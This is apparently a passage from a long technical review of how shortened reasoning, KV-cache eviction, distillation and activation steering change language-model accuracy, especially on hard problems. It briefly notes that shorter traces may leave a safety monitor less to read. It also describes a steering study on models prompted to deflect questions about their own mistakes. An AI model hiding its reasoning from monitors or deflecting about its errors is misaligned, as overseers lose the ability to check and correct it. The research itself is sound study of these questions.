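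Combining interventions is also risky because one may remove the parts that compensate for another. In the 410-million-parameter model, 0.80 logits of damage caused no harm when the suppression heads and selected backup heads could adjust, but it caused 0.73 logits of harm when Gupta and colleagues prevented both from adjusting.

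## What happens to hard problems when reasoning is shortened or discarded?

### Ways to cut reasoning

Pruning and quantization tend to make each step of a solution less reliable. Shortening or discarding a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily do that, but shortening allows the model fewer steps, and discarding prevents it from seeing earlier steps while it works on later ones.

The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is an effort setting. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can choose a level such as medium or high. At lower levels, the model thinks less and answers sooner. A hard token limit is cruder because it stops the model at a fixed length even if it hasn't reached an answer. A developer can also ask for brevity in the prompt.

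Other methods train the model to write less. During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, and a length penalty lowers the reward for long attempts. Cache eviction deletes parts of the model's stored record of what it has written, without limiting how much it writes.

### Why long derivations have less to spare

Reasoning models often find the right answer and then check it several times. The more of the trace that comes after the answer is first found, the more a developer can safely remove. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, the model first reached the right answer after an average of 1,681 of its 3,001 thinking tokens. On AIME 2025, it needed 7,791 of 8,562. A 40 percent cut could therefore remove only checking on MATH-500, but on AIME it would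 leave the model about a third short of the tokens it had needed to find the answer.

The contrast is weaker in some larger models. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B needed 74 percent of its trace on AIME 2025 and 47 percent on MATH-500, while DeepSeek-R1 needed 67 and 60 percent. The checking also has some value because it lets a model catch its own mistakes.

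A fixed token limit is harsher on hard problems than a percentage cut. Under a 32,000-token limit, one 4-billion-parameter model in Deng and colleagues' study wrote an average of 1,509 tokens per GSM8K problem and 21,442 per AIME problem. A limit of 10,000 would leave nearly all the GSM8K solutions intact but cut off at least half the AIME attempts.

Some steps are also harder to skip than others. A model can learn to jump from the Louvre to Europe without writing down Paris or France, but it can't easily skip the middle of a calculation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analysed this with a puzzle in which the model multiplies certain inputs, each either 1 or −1, and has to learn which ones count. If it writes out every intermediate product, each step depends on only two earlier values. If it skips a layer of products, each result depends on four. In their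 analysis, the number of training examples needed grows roughly as m^(2(r − 1)), where m is the length of the context and r is the number of values that jointly decide the result, which gives m² for two values and m⁶ for four. The analysis applies to models that learn to do some of their reasoning in hidden activations instead of text. A shorter text that still contains every necessary step avoids the problem.

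### Cuts that cost hard problems

Two studies of the same distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest that a tight token limit lowers scores more on problems with longer solutions. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Deng and colleagues measured 91.6 percent on MATH-500 and 90.2 percent on GSM8K. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, allowed only 2,048 tokens and measured 47 percent on MATH-500 and 70 percent on GSM8K. The studies also differed in how they sampled answers and how many questions they used, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. But the two scores were nearly equal at the higher limit, while at the lower limit the score on MATH-500, which has longer solutions, was 23 points below the score on GSM8K.

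Deng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the model an empty reasoning trace, so it had to answer without thinking first. Its score fell by 12.2 points on MATH-500 and by 3.2 on GSM8K. The starting scores were so close that the MATH-500 drop was larger however it is measured. Putting three test questions in one prompt also shortened the traces, but it lowered the scores on both tests by about 31 points, perhaps because it disrupted more than the length of the traces.

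Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most informative experiment on length penalties in *Think Right*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, once with a reward for right answers and once with an added reward for short answers, regardless of the problem's difficulty. OverthinkingBench contains simple questions, UnderthinkingBench hard puzzles, and BBEH especially difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy, with average reasoning length in brackets.

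| Test | Reward for right answers | Length reward added | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverthinkingBench | 90.0% (900 tokens) | 90.9% (400) | +0.11 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 77.4% (5,500) | 77.4% (2,400) | 0 |
| GPQA | 46.3% (5,700) | 44.1% (2,300) | −0.09 |
| AIME | 44.4% (7,900) | 37.8% (4,500) | −0.27 |
| UnderthinkingBench | 37.1% (5,700) | 29.6% (2,300) | −0.34 |
| BBEH | 18.1% (5,200) | 18.6% (2,100) | +0.03 |

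The model did as well as before on the easy questions but solved a fifth fewer of the hard puzzles, and no change of scale can explain that difference. An average would have hidden much of it, since the score over AMC, AIME, GPQA and BBEH fell by only 2 points. BBEH is an exception. The model did worst on it, yet its score held even though the traces shrank by more than half. A uniform loss of 0.3 in log-odds would have lowered that score by about 4 points. A low pass rate therefore doesn't always mean that a problem needs a long trace. A model may fail because it lacks the knowledge or the right idea, which more tokens won't supply.

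Preference training gave less consistent results. Deng and colleagues trained models to prefer the shorter of two correct solutions. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model lost 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and 0.2 on GSM8K, but two other models lost only about 1 point on AIME.

### Shortening that follows difficulty

Several newer methods try to shorten reasoning more on easy problems than on hard ones. Singh and colleagues' method, TRAAC, makes eight attempts at each training problem and uses the pass rate to class the problem as easy, medium or hard. It then deletes the reasoning steps that the model attends to least when it finishes thinking, removing more steps on easier problems. It also compares an attempt's length only with attempts at problems of similar difficulty. The trained model scored 45.5 percent on AIME with 6,700 tokens and 41.1 percent on UnderthinkingBench with 4,700. On both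 tests, it scored higher and used fewer tokens than the model trained only for right answers. TRAAC still used far more tokens on these tests than the model with the uniform length reward, so preserving accuracy on hard problems came partly at the expense of a smaller reduction in tokens.

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pressure to shorten reasoning on each problem in two ways. First, the training program records the shortest correct solution found so far. A correct attempt earns the full reward of 1 if it is at most 10 percent longer than that record, and 0.5 if it is longer. The target therefore tightens only after the model has found a shorter correct solution. Second, the program divides the training signal by the number of correct attempts. When most attempts fail, the signal is strong and mainly rewards getting the answer right. When all attempts succeed,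 their rewards differ only by length, so the model learns to be brief.

On MATH-500, the training shortened reasoning traces by 79.8 percent at level 1, the easiest, and by 65.4 percent at level 5, the hardest. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points at level 3 and 6.3 points at level 4. The trained model wrote "Wait" 86 percent less often, which may also leave a safety monitor less to read. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 27.9 to 28.8 percent while it wrote less than half as much.

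Shortening a model's reasoning can reduce its accuracy even when its score doesn't fall below the original model's, because the training also teaches the model to solve problems. In Singh and colleagues' study, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 27.6 percent on AIME. The version trained with the uniform length reward scored 37.8, about 10 points higher, but the same training without that reward reached 44.4. The short token limit exaggerates such gains. The untrained model averaged 9,200 tokens on AIME with a limit of 10,000, so many of its attempts were probably cut off, and any training that shortened them would have helped.

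Bian and colleagues varied the strength of the length reward but didn't train a matching model without it. The first column of this table shows the reward for a correct solution that is too long. When this reward is 0, such a solution earns no more than a wrong answer.

| Reward if correct but long | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35.8% (7,557 tokens) | 84.8% (2,343) |
| 0.5 (the default) | 28.8% (5,350) | 82.2% (1,417) |
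| 0.3 | 16.9% (2,781) | 70.4% (651) |
| 0 | 7.9% (1,510) | 43.6% (314) |

The default setting, which seemed to lose no accuracy compared with the original model, scored 7 points lower on AIME than the milder setting. Under the harshest penalty, the model solved 78 percent fewer AIME problems and 49 percent fewer MATH-500 problems than under the mildest. In log-odds, however, the drops were 1.9 on AIME and 2.0 on MATH-500, so AIME accuracy fell no more than a uniform loss in log-odds across both tests would predict.

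Deng and colleagues' method, ConPress, relies on reasoning models' tendency to write less about each question when a prompt contains several. Adding just "1+1=?" after a problem shortened its trace by 43 to 49 percent. Deng and colleagues gave models three questions at a time, kept the shortest correct trace for each question, and trained the models on those traces with one question per prompt. ConPress has no explicit rule about difficulty, but if a problem can't be solved briefly, short attempts at it fail and never enter the training data.

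Responses on MATH-500 shrank more at the easier levels, and accuracy stayed about the same at every level. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote 60 percent less on the test and scored 96.0 percent, up from 95.6. On AIME 2025, it wrote a third less and its score fell from 72.5 to 70.1 percent. That drop amounts to less than one of the test's thirty problems, so a small real loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

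### One method, four sets of results

Cheng and colleagues' method, LC-R1, rewards a correct attempt according to

1 − (its length / the length of the longest correct attempt at the same problem).

The comparison is between solutions to the same problem, so a long solution to a hard problem isn't judged against a short solution to an easy one. The program also trims each trace at the point where the right answer first appears, and it penalises the model for ending its reasoning before that point. Cheng and colleagues call the result "difficulty-agnostic", because traces shrank by a similar proportion on AIME problems of differing difficulty. The cut varied a good deal between tests, with the 7-billion-parameter model writing 35 percent less on AIME 2025 and 76 percent less on GSM8K.

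Its score fell by 1.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 3.5 on GSM8K, so it fell more on the easier test, in both points and log-odds. Cheng and colleagues then sampled 256 solutions to each AIME problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At high values of k, this shows whether a model can still solve problems that it usually fails. The curves before and after shortening almost coincided for every k from 1 to 128. This is the best evidence that a model can still solve the hardest problems it could solve before shortening, although it comes from one set of thirty problems.

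Other researchers got different results with LC-R1. Deng and colleagues also found a smaller loss on AIME 2025 (2.1 points) than on GSM8K (3.4). Bian and colleagues found a larger loss on the harder test, with scores falling from 54.0 to 47.7 percent on AIME 2024 and from 89.8 to 89.0 on MATH-500. In Singh and colleagues' tests, LC-R1 shortened Qwen3-4B's AIME traces from 9,200 to 2,600 tokens and halved its score, from 27.6 to 13.5 percent. Its score on the simple questions fell from 90.0 to 78.6. Both drops equal 0.90 in log-odds, so by that measure even this severe loss was the same on AIME as on the simple questions.

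Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much text the method removed. Singh and colleagues' version cut 72 percent on AIME, about twice the cut that Cheng and colleagues reported for a different model. Each of the three later studies also compared LC-R1 with a new method of its own, so the researchers had little reason to look for LC-R1's best settings.

### Deleting the record of earlier reasoning

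The key-value cache stores a key and a value for every token in each layer. To generate a new token, the model compares the new position with the stored keys to determine how much weight to give each stored value. Unlike rounding, eviction removes entries entirely, so the model can't use them again unless the software recomputes them.

Methods differ in what they delete. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from a short window of recent text. It originally compressed only the prompt, but Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues extended it to the model's own output as SnapKV-D. R-KV also favours deleting entries whose keys closely resemble others. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AvoKV-E* that such rules overlook entries that hold important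 content but that the model rarely reads, and entries too new for the model to have needed yet. Their method protects recent entries for a while and gives extra weight to entries with large values.

A fixed cache budget also applies the same limit to every problem, regardless of how long the reasoning trace is. With a budget of 512 entries, a model keeps about half of a 1,000-token trace but only about a twentieth of a 10,000-token one. Yu and colleagues had to use larger budgets on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500 because the AIME traces were longer.

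A good rule can keep the loss small even at tight budgets. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues tested four reasoning models with cache budgets of 128 to 512 entries and found that SnapKV-D sometimes beat the full cache. The table shows SnapKV-D's range of scores over the four budgets.

| Model | GSM8K, full cache | GSM8K, SnapKV-D | MATH-500, full cache | MATH-500, SnapKV-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 64% | 63–66% | 45% | 41–45% |
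| Distilled Llama 8B | 70% | 72–74% | 46% | 41–44% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 70% | 67–71% | 47% | 32–38% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 81% | 78–82% | 47% | 42–45% |

The GSM8K scores are close to those with the full cache. On MATH-500, SnapKV-D never scored higher than the full cache, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 9 to 15 points lower with it. Each score comes from only 200 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The 2,048-token limit also complicates the comparison. It had already removed many problems with long solutions from the full-cache scores, and the Qwen model wrote slightly more with SnapKV-D, which would have pushed more attempts over the limit.

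Cruder rules lowered accuracy far more, including on the easier test. With 128 entries, H2O reduced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy from 81 to 33 percent on GSM8K and from 47 to 20 percent on the harder MATH-500. The drop on GSM8K was larger in both percentage points and log-odds.

A method's score also depends on its implementation. For the distilled Llama with 256 cache entries, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues report that R-KV scored 5 percent on MATH-500, while Yu and colleagues report 66.8 percent. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues set a shorter limit than the 32,000 tokens Yu and colleagues allowed, but this can't account for the whole gap, since the full cache scored 46 percent under the shorter limit. In Yu and colleagues' tests, R-KV improved to 81.2 percent with 1,024 entries. Their own method scored 68.4 percent with 256 entries and 82.6 percent with 1,024.

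Eviction can also make a model write more. The distilled Llama finished nearly every MATH-500 problem within 32,000 tokens with the full cache, but with 256 entries, 102 to 119 of the 500 attempts ran to that limit, depending on the method. *KV-Rescue* (Cheong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The model either repeats a word or phrase endlessly or produces unrelated symbols. The paper tests a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that generated eight candidates for each step, from which a scoring model chose one. As the budget shrank to 128 and then 64 entries (plus the most recent 128 tokens), its MATH-500 score fell from 84.0 percent to 69.2 and then 52.8. At the smallest budget, the model generated 73 percent more tokens on MATH-500 and nearly three times as many on the much easier GSM8K.

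The extra text a model writes after cache eviction can cancel the benefit of the memory saved. Cheong and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model with the full cache on 8 problems at a time, and it solved 6.7 problems a minute. Eviction freed enough memory to run 64 at a time, but the model wrote so much more that it solved only 3.2 a minute.

Most of this damage came from missing information rather than lost ability. Cheong and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model propose steps alongside the 7-billion-parameter one, and they stopped degenerate text early. The smaller model kept a full cache, so it had access to the whole solution so far. With both changes, the MATH-500 score at the smallest budget rose from 52.8 to 82.2 percent.

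### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic cut reasoning in Claude Code in three ways, and users noticed a decline before the company's evaluations showed it. Anthropic gives its account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. On April 7, the company reversed the change, setting the default to high for most models and to a still higher level for Opus 4.7, its newest at the time.

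The second change deleted old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing older thinking from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The program was supposed to do this once per session, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of thinking. The model had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make strange choices. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster.

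The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which a standard benchmark run would not include. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The third change was an instruction in the prompt, added on April 16 to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

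A narrow set of tests can easily miss this kind of loss. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer in increasingly clipped language. On tests where the model only had to choose an answer, accuracy held up even under severe limits. Their five benchmarks included school science and common-sense questions but no competition problems or long programming tasks. Some scores seemed to improve, partly because the grading program could find the answer more easily in a short response. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so a word limit might do the most harm there. But its account doesn't break the losses down by difficulty, and the 3 percent figure comes from a single evaluation.

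Anthropic changed its release practices afterwards. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of individual lines. Any change that might trade away intelligence gets a waiting period, a wider set of evaluations and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, because the internal versions had helped to hide the caching bug. Anthropic's list of measures doesn't include reporting results by difficulty.

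## Does a distilled model keep up with its teacher on the hardest problems?

### Two ways to copy a teacher

A developer can train a smaller model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) instead of cutting the large model's reasoning short. When the student learns from solutions the teacher wrote, the developer usually discards the wrong ones first.

When the student instead learns to match the teacher's probabilities, training lowers the loss

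L = sum over all tokens v of q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v)),

where q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher often produces.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. These methods usually minimise the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller Qwen3 models were trained first on their teachers' answers and then on-policy.

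### From copied style to copied reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports on open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. These models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Human raters found them competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT.

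Distilling reasoning models has worked better. The student now trains on the teacher's full reasoning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 responses from its R1 model. They sampled 256 answers to each AIME 2025 problem. The original model solved 56.7 percent of the problems at least once, and doubling its attempts didn't raise that figure. The distilled version solved 70.0 percent, which is four more of the thirty problems.

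### The gap between teacher and student

A student can improve this much and still be far behind its teacher. The first two rows of the table use scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* on MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025. The other three rows come from *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), which distilled Qwen3-8B into smaller Qwen3 models and tested them on 200 GSM8K problems and on AIME 2026. Each of the last three columns lists the easier test first.

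| Student (teacher) | Easier test, teacher → student | Harder test, teacher → student | Points behind | Share of teacher's solves missing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (Qwen3-235B) | 98.0% → 96.8% | 81.5% → 70.4% | 1.2 / 11.1 | 1% / 14% | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B (DeepSeek-R1) | 97.3% → 94.3% | 70.0% → 49.6% | 3.0 / 20.4 | 3% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B (Qwen3-8B) | 93.7% → 89.6% | 67.4% → 32.9% | 4.1 / 34.5 | 4% / 51% | 0.55 / 1.44 |
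| Qwen3 1.7B (Qwen3-8B) | 93.7% → 75.7% | 67.4% → 5.7% | 18.0 / 61.7 | 19% / 92% | 1.56 / 3.53 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (Qwen3-8B) | 93.7% → 66.7% | 67.4% → 0.4% | 27.0 / 67.0 | 29% / 99% | 2.0 / 6.2 |

The two larger students missed far more of the problems their teachers solved on the harder test, but their gaps in log-odds were similar on both tests. They seem somewhat weaker at everything. The three smaller students were much further behind on the harder test by every measure.

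The long reasoning traces seem to explain the difference. *Solving Without Stopping* also distilled Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode turned off. The 4-billion-parameter student then scored 14.1 percent on AIME 2026 to the teacher's 16.3, and 91.9 percent on GSM8K to the teacher's 92.9, gaps of 0.17 and 0.14 in log-odds. The smaller students' gaps were also fairly similar on the two tests, at 0.8 and 1.0 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 and 1.8 for the smallest. The comparison with the thinking students isn't exact, because the non-thinking students started from a different version of each model and trained for longer.

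In thinking mode, many students failed to finish their reasoning. At every model size, the share of training responses in which the student ended its reasoning fell sharply at the sixth training step. When a student stopped, the teacher usually assigned the stop marker a high probability. But in a typical response where the student didn't stop, the teacher never assigned the marker a probability above about one in ten million. Training therefore reinforced some of the stops a student already made but didn't teach it to stop anywhere new.

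After distillation, the two smallest students hit the token limit in 54 and 63 percent of test attempts, up from 39 percent for both. On problems with answers of at least three digits, the right value appeared in 24 to 30 percent of these unfinished attempts, nearly seven times as often as expected by chance. Some of the apparent loss of problem-solving ability was therefore a failure to stop and give an answer.

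### How hard problems drop out of the training text

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the teacher solves 95 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. If the developer takes one solution per problem and keeps the correct ones, hard problems make up only 17 percent of the student's training data. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its method, which drops any problem the teacher can't solve. *DiffGate* (2026) tested a teacher on programming problems, with 16 attempts at each. The teacher produced at least one correct solution for 94 to 98 percent of the problems the student sometimes solved, but for only 42 to 50 percent of those the student never solved.

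Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities may avoid some of this loss, because the teacher can score the student's steps without solving the whole problem. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared on-policy distillation on 25,000 problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it solved in none, and 25,000 chosen at random. The students ended with almost the same overall accuracy, and those trained on problems the teacher failed did no worse than the others. They could still differ on hard items.

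A correct solution doesn't help a student model that can't learn from it. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) argues that the same reasoning chain can be too hard for one student and easy for another, so developers should judge difficulty relative to the student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. DeepSeek-R1's solutions often failed to produce a strong 3-billion-parameter student.

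Shortening the teacher's solutions makes them easier to copy but can remove steps that hard problems need. In *Less is More Tokens*, Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compress about 125,000 reasoning traces from large models. They wanted to preserve more detail on hard problems, but the compression removed 79 percent of the text at the lowest difficulty level and about 90 percent at most of the higher ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already distilled from R1, on the short versions. Its GSM8K score barely changed, from 88.0 to 88.5 percent, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 35.0 to 8.4 percent and its score on HMMT, another mathematics competition, fell from 24.4 to 2.2 percent.

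Training on short traces had cut the model's output from 6,360 tokens per AIME problem to 864. A further round of preference training raised the AIME and HMMT scores to 31.7 and 20.0 percent, but it also increased the output to 5,724 tokens per AIME problem.

*DiffGate* targets hard problems by giving the teacher more influence where the student rarely succeeds. For a 0.6-billion-parameter coding student, the largest gain came on problems it had previously solved in 5 to 11 of 16 attempts, where it succeeded in about one more attempt per problem. The gain was smaller on problems it had never solved.

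### Unlikely tokens and their repair

Many current models have vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so storing the teacher's probability for every token at every position takes a lot of space. Developers usually keep only the teacher's k most likely tokens, with k often between 10 and 128, and rescale both models' probabilities for those tokens to sum to 1. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the loss then doesn't depend on how much probability the student gives to the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if the teacher gives its top four tokens 80 percent of the probability and the student matches the teacher's relative proportions among those four, the loss is zero whether the student gives all the other tokens 20 percent or 60 percent.

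Khanbayov and Kurban measured the effect in training by distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 1-billion-parameter one with k set to 256. The student gave 7.8 percent of its probability to tokens outside the kept set. A student trained on the full vocabulary gave those tokens 4.7 percent, and the teacher gave them 2.2 percent. Adding ordinary next-token training, as developers usually do, reduced the discrepancy about fourfold. They also found that truncation mattered less than the choice of teacher and student.

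A different version of truncation has the opposite effect, making the student overconfident in the likely tokens. This happens when the developer rescales only the teacher's probabilities, which sets the target for every token outside the top k to zero. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Logit Sampling* while training a 300-million-parameter model from scratch. With the teacher's top 12 tokens, the student's prediction loss was 2.87, worse than the 2.81 it reached with no teacher. The loss was 2.75 with the full vocabulary and also with a random sample of about 12 tokens drawn according to the teacher's probabilities, because unlikely tokens then appeared in the sample in the right proportion on average.

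Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, repair the rescaled version by treating all the omitted tokens as one extra token. The loss is

sum over the top k tokens of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)), plus p_tail × ln(p_tail / q_tail),

where p_tail and q_tail are the total probabilities that the student and teacher give to everything else. With k set to 16 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, this raised the MATH-500 score from 68.8 to 77.9 percent and the AIME 2024 score from 13.8 to 16.7.

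Restoring unlikely tokens can help more on easier problems than on hard ones. In log-odds, the gain was 0.47 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on AIME. It was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the mathematics training, where the score rose from 23.1 to 76.3 percent. Truncation had therefore done the most damage on an easier test. This was an extreme case, because the student trained without the repair had collapsed, sampling unlikely tokens more and more often. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, the repair added 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on AIME. Huang and Wei report that the benefit shrinks as k grows or as the student gets closer to the teacher.

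### Problems the student could solve before

Distillation can also make a student stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally. Kim and colleagues trained the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on another teacher's correct solutions, using only problems that the student had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 percent. But it now never solved 7 of the 18 test problems that it had previously solved 1 to 4 times in 256 attempts, and 10 of the 34 that it had solved 5 to 16 times fell into a group with a lower success rate. For the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the corresponding counts were 2 and 0.

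Chance explains some of these losses. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 37 percent chance of failing all of another 256 attempts. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the losses on the 10 problems that started with more successes. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. However, DeepSeek's version also trained on more than 25 times as many responses, from a different teacher, so the amount of training may matter as much as new knowledge.

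Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* that on-policy distillation raised single-attempt accuracy in all eight student-teacher pairs tested. But in three of the four mathematics pairs, the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points. For one student on AIME 2024, single-attempt accuracy rose by 7.8 points, while the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell by 16.7 points, or five problems. The two coding pairs and two factual pairs improved on both measures.

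The two measures can move in opposite directions because they give different weight to hard items. Suppose a student's pass rate rises from 50 to 70 percent on one problem and falls from 1 to 0.1 percent on another. Its average pass rate rises from 25.5 to about 35 percent. In 1,000 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first problem either way, but its chance of solving the second falls from nearly 100 to 63 percent.

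### What distillation itself costs

A student that scores below its teacher may be too small to match it. Testing whether distillation itself lowers scores requires a comparison with a model of the same size trained another way. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen seems to show such a loss. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 98.0 percent on MATH-500 and 69.5 percent on AIME 2025, putting the distilled model 3.7 and 19.9 points behind. In log-odds, the gaps were 1.1 and 0.8, so the deficit wasn't concentrated on the harder test. The two models also came from different companies and used different training data, so distillation may not explain the whole gap.

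In a cleaner comparison, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen's MATH-500 score from 62.6 to 74.8 percent. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the improved model's correct answers, and it scored 74.2 percent, so distillation lowered the score by at most about half a point. However, the teacher was no larger than the student, and the paper doesn't break this result down by difficulty.

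Distillation can also be the better way to train a small model. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen3 developers got higher scores from it than from their full four-stage training, on single attempts and over 64 attempts, with a tenth of the computing time. Qwen3-14B, which was distilled, scored 70.4 percent on AIME 2025, slightly above QwQ-32B, a model more than twice its size. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports 83.3 percent on the same test for a distilled model with 4 billion parameters, which could write up to 102,400 tokens per answer.

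## What does activation steering cost, and do the usual checks find it?

### From contrasting examples to an edited model

Activation steering keeps all of a model's original weights, unlike distillation, which produces a different network. Any loss in performance therefore comes from the operator's edits to its activations while the model runs.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to make a dishonest model honest. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. The model answered each scenario twice, once when told to tell the truth and once when told to deflect. The usual steering direction v is the average activation in the honest answers minus the average in the deflecting ones. Herbster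 and colleagues instead fitted a classifier, which gave nearly the same direction.

They then tried every layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 at several strengths α, adding αv to the activation of every token in the prompt and the answer. They scaled v so that α = 1 covers the gap between the two averages. When told to deflect, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty without steering and 75 with α = 4 at layer 26. The unsteered model scored 93 when told to be honest.

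The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of answers, including ones the engineer didn't intend. If the honest answers are also longer and more apologetic, v will push the model towards length and apology too. One direction can also represent several unrelated concepts (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*). The differences between individual pairs of answers may also point in dissimilar directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours and found that steering was less reliable when they did.

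### Side effects and attempts to forecast them

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to noticing harmful intent, and steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 of them, one at a time. Another model graded every answer on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and graded behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the specific directions used and not just from disturbing the model.

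About 64 percent of the variation in these effects lay along one axis, from elaborate to terse answers. An edit meant to change a model's tone might therefore also shorten the working a hard problem needs. Ong and colleagues graded behaviour rather than accuracy, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects, although engineers often try to predict side effects from it. Side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, and cosine similarity can't capture this because it is symmetric. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

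Their own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They fit a linear map W from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and a probe r that detects one behaviour in those later activations. The forecast effect of direction v on that behaviour is the dot product of Wv and r. Among the largest forecast effects, the sign was right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. A simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other directions was better at identifying the largest effects. An evaluator can use the forecast to help decide what to test, but still has to run the test.

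### Steering compared with a written prompt

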